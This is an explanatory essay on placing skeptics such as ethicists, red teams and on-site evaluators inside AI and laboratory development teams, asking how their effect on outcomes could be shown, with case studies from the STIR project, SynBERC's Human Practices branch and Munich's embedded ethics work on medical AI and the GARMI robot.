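# Embedding Skeptics Inside AI Development Teams and Whether It Changes Outcomes

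## What it means to embed a skeptic and how an effect could be shown

An embedded skeptic is a person or group whose job includes doubting or criticising a project, and who works closely enough with the people building it to see the work while it can still change. Ethicists, social scientists, safety researchers and inspectors have all held such posts, in AI companies and, long before that, in laboratories, hospitals and banks. Outside review is more familiar, and in it people who do not work alongside the builders judge a finished or nearly finished product. Embedding a skeptic is more trouble than outside review, so what does a company gain and lose by doing it?

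Embedding mainly gives a skeptic time. A reviewer who first sees a product in its last month can recommend a warning or oppose the release, but by then the builders have chosen their data and their measures of success, and those choices are hard to undo. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) observe in *Embedded ethics* that ethics committees often first assess a medical AI system when it reaches clinical trials, after much of the development is over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues similarly that testing the final version of a general-purpose AI model shortly before release is too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it tests models for a living and wants to do more of that work from inside AI companies, but the point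 about timing still holds.

The company also gets criticism from someone who knows how the work is actually done. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that evaluators on the premises can question the people who run a safety system, sit in on meetings and compare the written procedure with the actual one. Staff may informally tell them about worries they have never taken to management, though some employees censor themselves around a visitor or move sensitive conversations to a channel the visitor cannot read. The drawbacks for the company include the staff time required, a greater risk of leaked secrets and the chance that the critic will find something it would rather not know. Critics also lose some of their independence.

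### Four arrangements

There are four main ways to embed a critic. One is embedded ethics, in which an ethicist or social scientist works as a member of the development team from the start. The ethicist attends the regular meetings even when nobody suspects an ethical problem, and so can notice problems the rest of the team would miss. The ethicist tends to ask broad questions, such as whom the product serves, who could come to harm, and sometimes whether anyone should build it at all.

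An internal red team has a narrower role. Its members are staff assigned to find faults in their own organisation's systems or arguments by attacking them. They produce demonstrations, such as a message that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, and these are harder to dismiss than worries. But a successful attack shows only that the system fails under that attack, and it rarely settles whether the project is a good idea.

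In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a question agree on a test and then run or oversee it together. Each side has to say beforehand which result would count against it. The skeptic is an opponent with an equal say over the method, and the collaboration usually ends with the test.

The skeptic can also be an outside evaluator who works on site, paid by another organisation but with access to the company's internal systems, documents and people. Charnock and colleagues call this arrangement an embedded assessment, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to adopt it. Inspectors at nuclear plants and large banks work in much the same way.

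Real posts mix these categories. For example, a sociologist may work in a company laboratory every day, like a team ethicist, but be paid by a university, like an outside evaluator.

### What the critic may do with a finding

Two critics can work in the same team and see the same documents but have different decision rights, meaning what they are entitled to do with a finding. The weakest is the right to advise, which the team can ignore. A right to demand an answer is a little stronger, because a team that refuses to act must give its reasons, preferably in writing. Escalation means taking an unresolved concern to someone with more authority. Some critics can delay a release until the team has dealt with their question, a few can veto it, and some can publish what they found.

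Charnock and colleagues set out the options for escalation and publication on two scales. Escalation ranges from no formal procedure, to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an oversight body such as the board, to a government body. Publication ranges from complete silence, to a statement that an assessment took place, to a summary of its findings, to a detailed report with evidence. A critic may have strong options for one and weak options for the other. A contract may also give an evaluator the right to publish findings but include an exit clause that lets the company block them, in which case the public learns only that an assessment took place.

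A formal veto that the critic would never dare to use may be less useful than advice from someone the lead engineer respects. Still, a dispute is a bad time to find out who has the final say, and McLennan and colleagues want teams to settle that before the work begins.

### Trust, dependence and capture

A team will tell a colleague things it would never tell an inspector. This trust is a large part of the value of embedding a skeptic, but the closeness that produces it also makes the skeptic dependent on the team. The team may control the skeptic's salary, next contract or access to the work. The dependence may also simply be social, as when the skeptic eats lunch with the team.

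Capture occurs when a critic's judgement or conduct drifts towards the interests of the people being judged, through pay, career, friendship or dependence on them for access. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. For example, a critic might learn that blunt memos go unread and start to write gentler ones. After two years, it may be hard even for the critic to tell whether the gentler tone is still a tactic or reflects a milder view.

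Working for an outside employer only partly protects a skeptic from the developer's influence. AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing that access. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators whom a company funds or commissions are not truly independent, because the company has chosen the assessment and controls its terms. Many experts on the most advanced AI also own equity in the companies that make it, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that the lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.

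Disclosure helps readers judge the risk of capture. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for reporting on AI evaluations, covers how the organisers selected the auditors and whether the evaluated organisation had paid them before. But these details show only whether capture is likely. Showing that it has happened would take evidence that the critic's judgement had changed. One could, for example, compare what the critic said about similar faults in the first and third years, or give the same findings to a colleague who never worked on site. Charnock and colleagues recommend something like the second check as a safeguard for long assessments.

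Retention, meaning whether critics and their posts last long enough to matter, is a separate problem. A critic can leave a post that survives, or stay on in another job after a reorganisation abolishes it. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI" (the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, safety and related concerns) and found that design, policy and user-facing roles in this work are often fragile and lack job security. Thin staffing drives burnout, as people work beyond their formal roles to fill the gaps.

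Keeping critics longer can conflict with preventing capture, because some remedies for capture work by moving people on. Rotating evaluators limits how friendly they become with their hosts, but each newcomer has to learn the systems again. Cooling-off periods, which temporarily bar evaluators from taking jobs with companies they have assessed, make evaluators harder to recruit. Long tenure also doesn't prove that a critic is independent, since a thoroughly captured critic may stay for decades.

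### Four levels of effect

Asking whether a critic makes a difference means asking four questions: whether the team notices something new, whether it works differently, whether it decides differently, and whether anything changes for users or the public.

A company is building a program that sorts patients' messages to a clinic by urgency. An ethicist on the team doubts the training dataset because the messages all come from two city hospitals and hardly any seem to be from people writing in a second language. An engineer counts and finds that such patients wrote 2 percent of the messages, though they make up 20 percent of the people at the clinics that will use the program. The team then changes its process by adding a check before every release that reports the error rate for second-language writers separately. The first check comes out badly, and the team decides to delay the launch by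 six weeks while it collects more messages. If all goes well, the program then tells fewer seriously ill people that they can wait.

The skeptic's objection can fail to improve the outcome at any step. The team might agree that the gap is interesting and carry on. It might add the check but ignore the result, which is close to what Deng and colleagues call symbolic compliance, where procedures satisfy the rules without changing practice. It might delay the launch and collect new messages that turn out not to help.

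The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook on measuring whether public programmes work, describes a similar "results chain". It runs from resources and activities to outputs, which the people running a programme control, and then to outcomes, which also depend on what other people do. Meetings attended and memos written are a critic's outputs, which are easy to count but provide little evidence about what happens to patients.

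Research on responsible AI has tended to stop short of measuring outcomes. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, including checklists and software, meant to help developers deal with ethical problems. Most of the evaluations measured how easy the tool was to use. Few measured whether using it changed how people built AI, let alone how the AI then affected people. The study covers tools, not human critics, but a survey of whether engineers enjoy working with their ethicist would have the same gap.

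### Why an effect is hard to show

To say that the ethicist in the example made a difference is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the ethicist, the counterfactual. The World Bank handbook writes the comparison as

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

where Y is the outcome of interest, P is 1 if the programme was present and 0 if it was absent, and α is the effect. Let Y be the number of urgent cases that the program wrongly marks as able to wait, per 10,000 messages, and let P stand for the ethicist. Suppose the figure was 40 in trials before the ethicist arrived and is 30 a year later. It is tempting to credit the ethicist with preventing 10 errors. But perhaps a better language model would have brought the figure down to 32 anyway. Then α is 30 − 32, and the ethicist prevented 2. Or perhaps the company had meanwhile taken on clinics with more complicated patients,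 and without the ethicist the figure would have climbed to 45. Then the ethicist prevented 15. The before-and-after figures are identical in all these stories.

Nobody can observe what a team with an ethicist would have done that same year without one. If the ethicist spots a gap in the data, an engineer might well have spotted it a week later.

Comparing companies that have critics with companies that do not can also mislead, because companies choose whether to have one. A critic will look more effective than they are if the company was already unusually careful, and less effective if it hired them after a scandal. The timing of assessments can create a similar bias. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who are free to decide when an assessment happens may prefer moments when they expect a favourable result.

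A critic's success is also hard to see. In the example, the sales department can say when the six-week delay happened and what it cost, but nobody can identify the patients who were spared harm. If the launch then goes smoothly, people may conclude that there was never much to worry about. A critic can also abuse this by taking credit for every year in which nothing goes wrong.

Much of the available evidence is self-reported. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are useful for learning how a critic's job works and why it is frustrating, but they are a poor way to measure an effect. Critics want to believe they made a difference, and managers want to believe they listened. Even honest participants do not know what they would have done if the critic had not been there.

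### What stronger evidence looks like

Random assignment deals best with the problem of choice. A company with forty product teams could draw lots to give twenty of them a critic, then follow all forty. Because chance alone decides who gets one, careful teams should be split roughly equally between the two groups. Leaving out teams that ignore their critic would bring back the problem of choice, so they should be counted too. Comparing all the teams that received a critic with all those that did not measures the effect of the policy as it would really operate. This is an "intention-to-treat" estimate in the World Bank handbook's terms.

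Such a trial could probably show whether critics change checks and decisions. Showing that they prevent injuries would be much harder, because serious harms are rare and a sample of forty is small. Some of the critics' influence would also spread between the groups, since critics talk to one another and engineers change teams.

When critics can't be assigned to teams at random, the next best method is to measure teams with and without critics before and after the critics join. Suppose error rates fall from 40 to 30 in teams with critics, and from 41 to 33 over the same months in teams without them. The first group improved by 10 and the second by 8, so the critics' estimated effect is a reduction of 2. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without critics.

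Cochrane EPOC's *What study designs can be considered for inclusion in an EPOC review* (2017), guidance for people who review research on the organisation of health care, suggests accepting such comparisons only if each group has at least two sites. With only one site per group, anything peculiar to either site could explain the result. If there is no comparison group, reviewers can still consider studies that take at least three measurements before the change and three after, to see whether the trend changes. The guidance strongly discourages plain before-and-after studies without a control.

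Where no experiment is possible, a dated record of what the critic advised, what the team accepted, and what it rejected and why can provide some evidence of the critic's effect. If Monday's minutes show that the team had resolved to launch, the critic's memo arrives on Tuesday, and Wednesday's minutes show that the team postponed the launch because of the memo, it becomes harder to believe that the team would have postponed anyway. Rejected advice matters as much as accepted advice, because a record of accepted advice alone makes any critic look influential and may contain only suggestions that required no sacrifice from the team.

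## Social scientists in engineering and synthetic biology laboratories

The social scientists who moved into engineering and biology laboratories in the 2000s wanted to improve on the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence the whole of human DNA. The programme was called ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, quote a description of it as the largest ethics project in history, but they objected that its scholars dealt with the consequences of sequencing after the science was done, trying to work out which uses society should restrict. Erik Fisher, a humanities adviser to engineers at the University of Colorado, had a similar objection. According to Anthony Stavrianakis's *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, Fisher thought the programme was outside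 the practice of science and could do little except point out issues.

Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) view the programme more favourably in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*. They describe it as an early attempt to integrate social questions into technical work, and a forerunner of the ethicists who now join medical AI teams. Both this view and the more critical one are fair, because the programme belonged to the genome project but its scholars mostly worked apart from the people doing the sequencing.

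Fisher and Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, each tried to close that distance. Fisher met weekly with individual researchers to discuss decisions they already had to make, and scientists asked for more of these meetings. Rabinow led one of the four branches of a large research centre and wanted to change how a new field worked. He lost his post and later resigned. Stavrianakis, an anthropologist and a student of Rabinow's, worked on both projects and was dissatisfied with both.

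### Fisher's decision protocol

A US law required the government to integrate societal concerns into nanotechnology research. To learn what that could mean at a laboratory bench, Fisher spent 33 months with a thermal engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He called his approach "midstream modulation". Midstream is the stage between officials' funding decisions and regulators' decisions about what people may sell, when researchers make many small choices about materials, methods and waste. Modulation is a gradual shift in those choices. Fisher aimed only to make researchers aware that they could decide differently, not to change their decisions. In slides on the website of CSPO, the science policy consortium he later joined at Arizona State University, he asked, "Can decisions be otherwise?" One researcher in the laboratory did change several decisions.

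His tool was a sheet of paper divided into four boxes. The first is for the opportunity, a situation that calls for a commitment to a course of action. The second is for considerations, which are whatever might influence the choice, such as cost, safety, a supervisor's wishes or the public's reaction. The third is for alternatives, the courses of action the researcher believes are available. The fourth is for the outcomes of choosing an alternative in light of the considerations. The visitor takes the researcher through the boxes by asking questions, goes back when a new consideration suggests another alternative, and repeats the exercise for later decisions.

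Fisher's favourite example, which he told to the people he trained, began when a doctoral student in Colorado described an experimental material as "messy". This was the opportunity, because the material was not really good enough. One consideration was that the student's laboratory director had designed the experiment around only this material. Fisher and the student spent several weeks discussing what was wrong with it and which alternatives might work. The outcome was a different material that was better for the experiment and the environment, and the change opened a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

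The sheet plausibly helped the student question something the director had settled. But the student was already unhappy with the material, and an experimental reason alone would have been enough for the switch. The example therefore cannot show that an environmental concern would prevail if acting on it made the experiment worse.

Stavrianakis took the same sheet to a laboratory in Basel in 2009 and used it more than a hundred times. In one session he worked through a decision with Giovanni, a researcher improving a process for making a type of antibiotic. The opportunity was how to bring the drug to market. Under considerations, Giovanni said that few drug companies were investing in antibiotics, though growing resistance would eventually make them do so. His alternatives were to make enough of the drug for clinical trials and then look for a pharmaceutical partner, or to approach cosmetics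 companies, since the drug also worked against acne. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping to provoke more thought. About a week later Giovanni said that a large local drug company had hired him.

The procedure in Basel ran properly, but a researcher can fill in all four boxes intelligently and never question what the work is for. Giovanni named his constraints clearly and moved from treating dangerous infections to treating acne without any sign that the change troubled him.

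### From unnoticed to deliberate change

Fisher's theory divides change into three stages. At the de facto stage, social assumptions already influence the work, but nobody remarks on them. At the reflexive stage, the researcher notices the influence. At the deliberate stage, the researcher acts differently because of it. The person running the sessions tags notes and conversations by stage over the weeks, producing a rough, dated record of the steps from a remark to an action.

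Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, traced such a sequence in a German research project on the pandemic. Five early-career scientists agreed to twelve weekly sessions, and one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. In the first week, at the de facto stage, one of the remaining four said that explaining results to the public would mean less time in the laboratory. In the second week, the scientist reasoned that conversations with the public could help people trust the results, which the researchers tagged as reflexive. By the twelfth week, encouraged by friendly reactions from members of the public, the scientist had resolved to present work at the institute's open science day, a decision the researchers tagged as deliberate.

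The trail is useful because it shows which links are weak. The last step is only a plan to attend an event, and the friendly public may have done more to produce it than the twelve sessions did. The researchers asked everyone the same questions before and after the sessions, and found that people talked more about society the second time. Anyone who had just spent three months answering questions about society would be expected to do that, whether or not they behaved differently at work. The researchers also reported that one participant redistributed project money within a research group and another looked for ways to make a product cheaper. Yaddanapudi and colleagues write that the sessions "documented, and in some cases stimulated" changes, which is about the strongest claim that a study of four people without a comparison group can support. They also mention that researchers have used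 the method on artificial intelligence, though their own participants worked in virology, physics and engineering.

### What changed in the laboratories

The Colorado study involved one laboratory and one unusually committed visitor. To see whether other people could get similar results elsewhere in less time, Fisher set up the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, or STIR, with money from the US National Science Foundation. In *STIR*, their annual report on the project, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe a core of twenty studies, in which ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories that worked on similar science in different places. The project later grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, each planned to last twelve weeks, according to the award summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

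Scientists most often changed how they talked. At first, many denied that they made decisions. The director of a genetics laboratory told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, that nobody there really did. Later, at the end of a session, one of the people she worked with exclaimed that this was a decision after all. That person had noticed something new, but may also have picked up the vocabulary from Conley, who came every week with a sheet about decisions.

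Some changes were more tangible. Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, gave a talk to one of his two laboratories that raised critical questions about its ethics and safety practices. An argument followed, and several people went back to wearing lab coats. In a British laboratory, Paul Ellwood worked with a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After tests of the wet cycle found nothing, the researcher switched to the dry cycle, an idea that had come up in an earlier session with the sheet, and got revealing results. Conley's genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

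The case that bears most clearly on harm comes from an environmental engineering laboratory in the United States. Bastien Miorin, a political science student, asked its members how they disposed of nanomaterials. One member called the discussion "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might worry. Soon afterwards, he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they counted as hazardous waste, but the group could not settle the question. He and Miorin then concluded that such conversations can be worthwhile even when they do not change practice at once, because they reveal policy gaps that only people working in the lab would encounter.

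The visitors who reported these changes were present before and after them, and kept notes, recordings and the sheets. But they had good reason to hope for change, and Fisher and Guston were reporting to the agency that funded the work. Their illustrative examples, chosen from many weeks of observation, include changes in practice in at least six of the ten core students' studies, but they don't suggest that every laboratory changed.

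The paired laboratories cannot show what effect the visits had, because Fisher and Guston put a student with a protocol in both members of each pair. They wanted to compare the pressures on different laboratories and how they responded. To estimate the effect of the visits, they would have needed laboratories where nobody asked the questions, or where a student only watched for the first twelve weeks. Without these, they could only compare laboratories before and after the visits. One of the scientists who put a lab coat back on told Schuurbiers that he or she had already been thinking of doing so, even though it would raise eyebrows. The talk may only have brought the decision forward, or the scientist might otherwise have kept thinking about it for years.

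A year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said that some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought the changes that lasted were those connected to what the graduate student involved wanted from the research. This is one person's recollection, and the only evidence of how long the changes lasted, but it fits the dishwasher tests and the messy material, where the considerate choice was also the better experiment.

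Fisher himself pressed for stronger evidence at a 2010 workshop, which Stavrianakis recorded. Schuurbiers distinguished two kinds of learning there. In first-order learning, which he said included health and safety, scientists get better at what they already want to do. In second-order learning, they question the values and the research system behind their work. His example of the second was a student who had thought of putting a human gene into a mouse but chose a mouse gene instead, because where the gene came from was "a bit ethical". Fisher asked whether the thought had stayed with the student or affected anything later, and Schuurbiers had only hunches. Fisher replied that consequences would be enough to make him care, but proof of reflection was not.

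Stavrianakis drew a different lesson from the exchange. He argues that if success is judged by visible changes in laboratory practice, the visitor ends up helping scientists do better what they were already doing. Fisher had told his recruits that one goal was to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down. A critic with that goal has a reason to avoid any question whose answer is that the research should slow down. Fisher chose this constraint at the outset because he thought laboratories would tolerate nothing else. Nobody's judgement drifted, so it would be a stretch to call this capture. But Fisher was not entirely happy with the constraint, and Stavrianakis quotes him wondering whether "we're simply doing the modern project better."

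### Human Practices at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) began in 2006 as a collaboration of five universities led by Berkeley. Its scientists wanted to turn biology into an engineering discipline, with standard genetic parts that people could order and combine. Three of its four branches dealt with parts, devices and the cells that would house them. The fourth, Human Practices, covered ethics, security and social questions. The National Science Foundation, which gave the centre about $23.3 million, required it to do such research. The biologists therefore had no choice about having a Human Practices group, unlike the laboratory directors who agreed to host Fisher's students.

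Rabinow led the group, and Gaymon Bennett directed its work on ethics. They did not want to repeat ELSI or to serve as a commission whose involvement ends when it publishes a report. In their 2007 paper they say that collaboration takes more than observation and advice, and that everyone involved, including the biologists, would have to adjust basic working habits. They hoped to spot problems while research was under way and to redirect scientific, political and economic practice in response. Their purpose was "flourishing", their translation of a Greek term for a good life. They admitted they did not yet know what form their methods would take.

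Rabinow and Bennett did know some of the problems. DNA synthesis was getting faster and cheaper, and the know-how was spreading on the internet. They argued that technical safeguards against accidents would not deal with people who meant harm, and that national rules would not be enough. They wanted continuous watchfulness and some preparation for dangers nobody had yet classified.

The biologists did respond to some criticism. Jay Keasling, the centre's director, led a project to make an ingredient for malaria drugs in engineered microbes. Public health critics feared that heavy use of one drug would speed up resistance to it. According to Rabinow and Bennett, the synthetic biologists accepted this and began working to make combination treatments possible. The criticism concerned a particular product, and the biologists could act on it in their own laboratory.

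Work on biosecurity went much worse. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011) reprints a New York Times article by Jennifer Gollan, to whom both sides gave their accounts. Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and preparedness, in memos, papers and private conversations with Keasling, and that the centre had largely ignored his proposals. He feared that somebody could order harmless-looking DNA sequences and assemble them into a virus, and he had come to think the scientists were "profoundly irresponsible".

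Keasling said that Rabinow had not done his job, because he had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. He called the scenario of a terrorist ordering custom sequences from a company "kind of far-fetched", and SynBERC maintained that its DNA and proteins were of the kinds biologists had used since the 1970s. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, was more conciliatory. He said the centre had always been interested in the security proposals, but the biologists waited for Rabinow to lead while Rabinow waited for them to show enthusiasm. Costa also said that Rabinow never wrote a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand, and that companies had asked for advice on talking to the public after a disaster but received none. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

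Part of the trouble may have been that nobody had settled who was responsible for security. OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, the centre's own description of the branch, assigns applied work on security and health risks to Kenneth Oye at MIT and "Ethics and Ontology" to Rabinow. Gollan, however, says Rabinow was meant to evaluate both security and ethics and report to the centre's top administrators. In either case, he could only advise.

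In March 2010 the National Science Foundation had said that parts of the research on security and risk seemed mainly observational instead of "proactive and developmental", and that progress would need a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy replaced Rabinow, an anthropologist. Endy was a bioengineer and the centre's strategic director, and he had helped to lead the effort to build standard biological parts. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until July 2011 and then resigned. Three of his doctoral students, including Stavrianakis, also left.

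*Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* (Sharp 2012), a sympathetic review of Rabinow and Bennett's book about the experience, calls the removal mysterious and largely unexplained. The foundation's criticism explains part of it. That criticism came more than a year before the quarrel reached the newspapers, so Keasling did not invent the complaint afterwards to answer Rabinow. But the foundation would not tell Gollan the reasons for its recommendation. Sharp also reports that the book describes biologists who were dismissive, uninterested and sometimes hostile towards the group. If so, the biologists were partly responsible for any lack of results.

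The 2007 paper gives Costa some support. Its three design principles are "emergence, flourishing, and remediation", and a biologist would not learn from it what to do differently in the lab. But it is an early working paper written in the language of anthropology, and Rabinow's later memos to Keasling may have been far plainer. It is hard to tell from the public evidence whether the centre ignored usable advice or never got any, and both could easily be partly true.

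### Whether small requests explain the difference

Fisher's method seems to have had more success largely because it asked for little and threatened nobody. His visitors left after about twelve weeks, had no power over the work, and suggested no values of their own. Directors chose to host them, which probably kept out the laboratories most hostile to the idea. The changes required few resources, and the lasting ones served the scientists' own aims. Nobody in these accounts gave up a project or a promising line of research because of a conversation with a visitor.

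But the method sometimes made scientists uncomfortable. Some feared that the visitor had come to enforce ethics. The talk about safety caused an argument, and the question about waste annoyed the man who later acted on it. Federica Lucivero, a philosopher, pointed out to one laboratory group that it was justifying its research with two contradictory visions. The director told her, half in jest, that she made them think about things they were not supposed to think about, and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda.

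It is also unclear whether Rabinow failed because he asked for too much. The foundation complained that his group observed but did not develop enough, and Costa says that the companies wanted more from it. If they are right, a sharper, more demanding proposal might have fared better. By Rabinow's account, the centre did not want to hear any proposal that took the danger seriously. The two projects also differed in length, funding, personalities and subject, so comparing them cannot show how much the size of the request mattered.

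It seems to matter more whether the person hearing the criticism could act on it. A doctoral student can wear a lab coat or run a different test tomorrow, but no single biologist at SynBERC could decide how DNA companies around the world should screen their orders. An embedded critic who raises that question needs a route to people who can. Miorin's laboratory met the same limit on a much smaller question. The researcher could stop using the municipal bin on his own, but neither he nor his colleagues could establish whether nanomaterials were hazardous waste.

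## Ethicists on medical AI and publicly funded AI projects

McLennan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Technical University of Munich, proposed an embedded ethics model for medical AI in which the critic stays with the team from the first plans until the product reaches the clinic. Erik Fisher's visitors, by comparison, usually left a laboratory after about twelve weeks. McLennan's group doubted that written principles were enough. One review had found 84 documents of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, but few of the developers who had to apply them had systematic training in ethics.

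The group defines an ethical issue as any point on which the team, the scholarly literature or wider society is unsure or divided about what to do. The ethicist looks for such points throughout the project and works through them with the developers, usually offering several defensible options instead of a ruling.

McLennan and colleagues think the ethicist should ideally be a dedicated member of the team. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, who has worked with researchers at Harvard's Wyss Institute for more than 15 years, attending lab meetings, co-writing papers and helping to draft research protocols. A team that cannot afford this can have an outside ethicist join its regular meetings, in person or online. McLennan and colleagues reject the cheaper option of calling an ethicist only when the developers suspect a problem. Lunshof's co-author Rijssenbeek similarly argues in Harvard Catalyst's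 *Providing ethical guidance when translating science into technology* that occasional review by an outsider is not enough.

At the start of the project, the team agrees how often to meet, who attends and how to handle disagreements. When an issue comes up, the ethicist looks for earlier work on similar cases and explains which ethical theory the analysis relies on and why it suits the project. Ideally the team later publishes the main issues, its reasoning and any unresolved disagreements, as far as confidentiality allows. The ethicist needs training in ethical analysis, which can come from sociology or anthropology as well as philosophy, and a basic understanding of the technology and the branch of medicine that will use it.

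The proposal is less definite about power. The lead developer might keep the final decision, or the team might share it. McLennan and colleagues deliberately give the ethicist no role in governing the technology, because they think it would hinder open conversation. But they also expect that regulation, certificates or other enforcement will sometimes be necessary to prevent "ethics washing", in which a company points to its ethicists as proof of good conduct and ignores their advice. Enforcement is compatible with keeping the ethicist out of governance only if someone else does the enforcing. McLennan and colleagues mention the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning about unequal power.

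### What nine methods produced

*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Munich group applied the model in seven health AI projects from 2019 onwards. The embedded researchers attended regular team meetings and worked in the same building as the developers when they could. They also used nine other, more formal methods.

| Method | Project | What it produced |
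|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | Several projects | Maps of who had an interest in the work and where those interests clashed, as a starting point for interviews and observation |
| Literature review | DR-AI and BIOMAP (skin disease) | Articles in dermatology journals on the ethics of AI and of biomarkers, the biological signs used to predict or classify disease |
| Observation | NEUROTECH (treatments for mental dysfunction) | The conclusion that trials of brain implants need exit plans, and a list of who should help write them |
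| Interviews with colleagues | Geriatronics (robots for older people) | An account of how engineers' ideas about healthcare shaped their designs, followed by workshops with healthcare workers |
| Focus groups | Geriatronics | Nursing students' concerns, and ways of using the robots that the researchers had not thought of |
| Interviews with patient representatives and experts | BIOMAP | Material for policy recommendations |
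| Bias analysis | METHAD (advice on moral dilemmas in hospitals) and MedAIcine (medical imaging) | An additional factor for the METHAD program to consider, and evidence that X-ray software worked worst for old women |
| Workshops | DR-AI and Geriatronics | A published summary of a model's uses and limits, and a shared statement of what responsible robotics requires |
| Joint publication | Geriatronics | Papers written with engineers, including design requirements for a robot's data recorder |

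Most of these results are things the team or its readers learned. For example, the X-ray researchers tested programs that learn to spot abnormal chest X-rays and found that the performance gap between men and women was larger among old patients than among young ones. A developer who checked sex and age separately could have missed how badly the programs served old women. Willem and colleagues present this as a reason for more careful testing, but don't report that anyone changed a program because of it.

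METHAD did involve a change to the software itself. Its team was building an algorithm to help with moral decisions in medical institutions. They included estimates of quality of life after treatment because they argued that the algorithm should not judge a treatment only by how much longer the patient might live. But the ethicist helped build the algorithm, in a team of four with two software engineers and a doctor, so the project probably had no one independent to question whether a hospital should want such a program at all.

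All this takes a lot of time, so Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project. They advise teams that cannot afford one to embed someone for selected phases. They also found that technical colleagues often wanted the embedded researcher to act as an ethics board and judge whether the team's research was acceptable. The embedded researchers were willing to do some of this but wanted a clear limit on it, to leave time for deeper analysis.

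### From a worry about accountability to a data recorder

The best documented change from these projects concerns GARMI, a humanoid robot that the Geriatronics group in Munich is developing to assist older people. Ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and roboticists describe more than four years of working together on it in *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024). The embedded team started work two years after Geriatronics began, when the engineers were building their first prototype. A separate grant paid for the team, which included two Geriatronics roboticists who acted as go-betweens.

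The social scientists' first serious criticism was of how the engineers consulted carers. The engineers showed them videos, assured them there was nothing to fear and had them operate a robot arm. They asked for feedback, but their main aim was to get carers to accept the robot. The social scientists objected that nobody could learn much about nursing that way. They brought three robotics researchers and three nursing experts together to build Lego models of care robots and discuss what the robots should be like. Later the whole team ran focus groups with healthcare workers and members of the public. The public sessions were less useful for design, because people kept bringing up superintelligence and robots replacing nurses altogether.

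The embedded ethicists had been working on the philosophical concept of responsibility. In discussions about GARMI, the lawyers raised the more immediate problem of how to hold anyone accountable if the robot hurt somebody. An investigator would need to reconstruct what had happened, so the technical members proposed a data recorder. The focus groups then persuaded the team that nurses and older users, as well as engineers, should be able to understand the recording, because they might need to take part in an investigation. The team therefore decided to build a recorder that would display the incident visually and store as little data as possible.

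In this case, a concern can be traced to a design decision, and the decision is more substantial than anything in the other Munich projects. The engineers suggested the recorder themselves, so they might well have added it anyway. The display for people without technical training looks more like a contribution of the embedded researchers. It is unclear whether the display helps anyone, because Breuer and colleagues describe a research robot and report no accident in which a nurse or patient used the recording. The recorder was also something Geriatronics could readily want, whereas the criticism of the consultations was more awkward for the engineers. Breuer and colleagues say this criticism influenced how Geriatronics involved outsiders, but they give less detail about that change.

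The arrangement worked better for the project than for some of its participants. Doctoral students found the joint work harder to keep up as their degrees progressed, because universities expected them to prove themselves within their own disciplines. A critic who stays for four years may come to understand the technology very well but still have to leave the work to get a job.

### When the funder requires an ethics team

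In Munich, the embedded team had its own money and a host that wanted to cooperate. Conditions were much worse in two large American research consortia that had to include ethics work to get federal funding. Researchers examined them for *Leadership in the Equitable and Ethical Design of Science and Engineering*, a project that evaluates past attempts to build ethical and social analysis into scientific research. Each consortium had a coordinating centre with an ethics working group, and several separate projects on AI in biomedicine with ethics teams.

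The researchers read funding documents, websites and press releases to find out what the funders and project leaders had promised. They then interviewed 17 people, for about an hour each, about what had happened. Eight had expertise in ethics or bioethics, five had expertise in informatics or computer science, and one was a program officer at a funding agency. At least two researchers coded each transcript.

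Nobody had settled what the ethics teams were for. The funders wanted "ethically sourced" data, but one ethicist said that "nobody knows what it means." Some data scientists thought that correcting a biased algorithm was ethics work, while one bioethicist wanted to ask how the data had been collected, who had a say in it and whom the resulting tools might harm. People also disagreed about whether medical records with the names removed were data about people. Sharing data openly conflicted with protecting patients' privacy, and one interviewee saw more of both sides when clinicians and lawyers were in the same room. These disagreements were about what matters, so a better definition in the funding documents would not have ended all of them.

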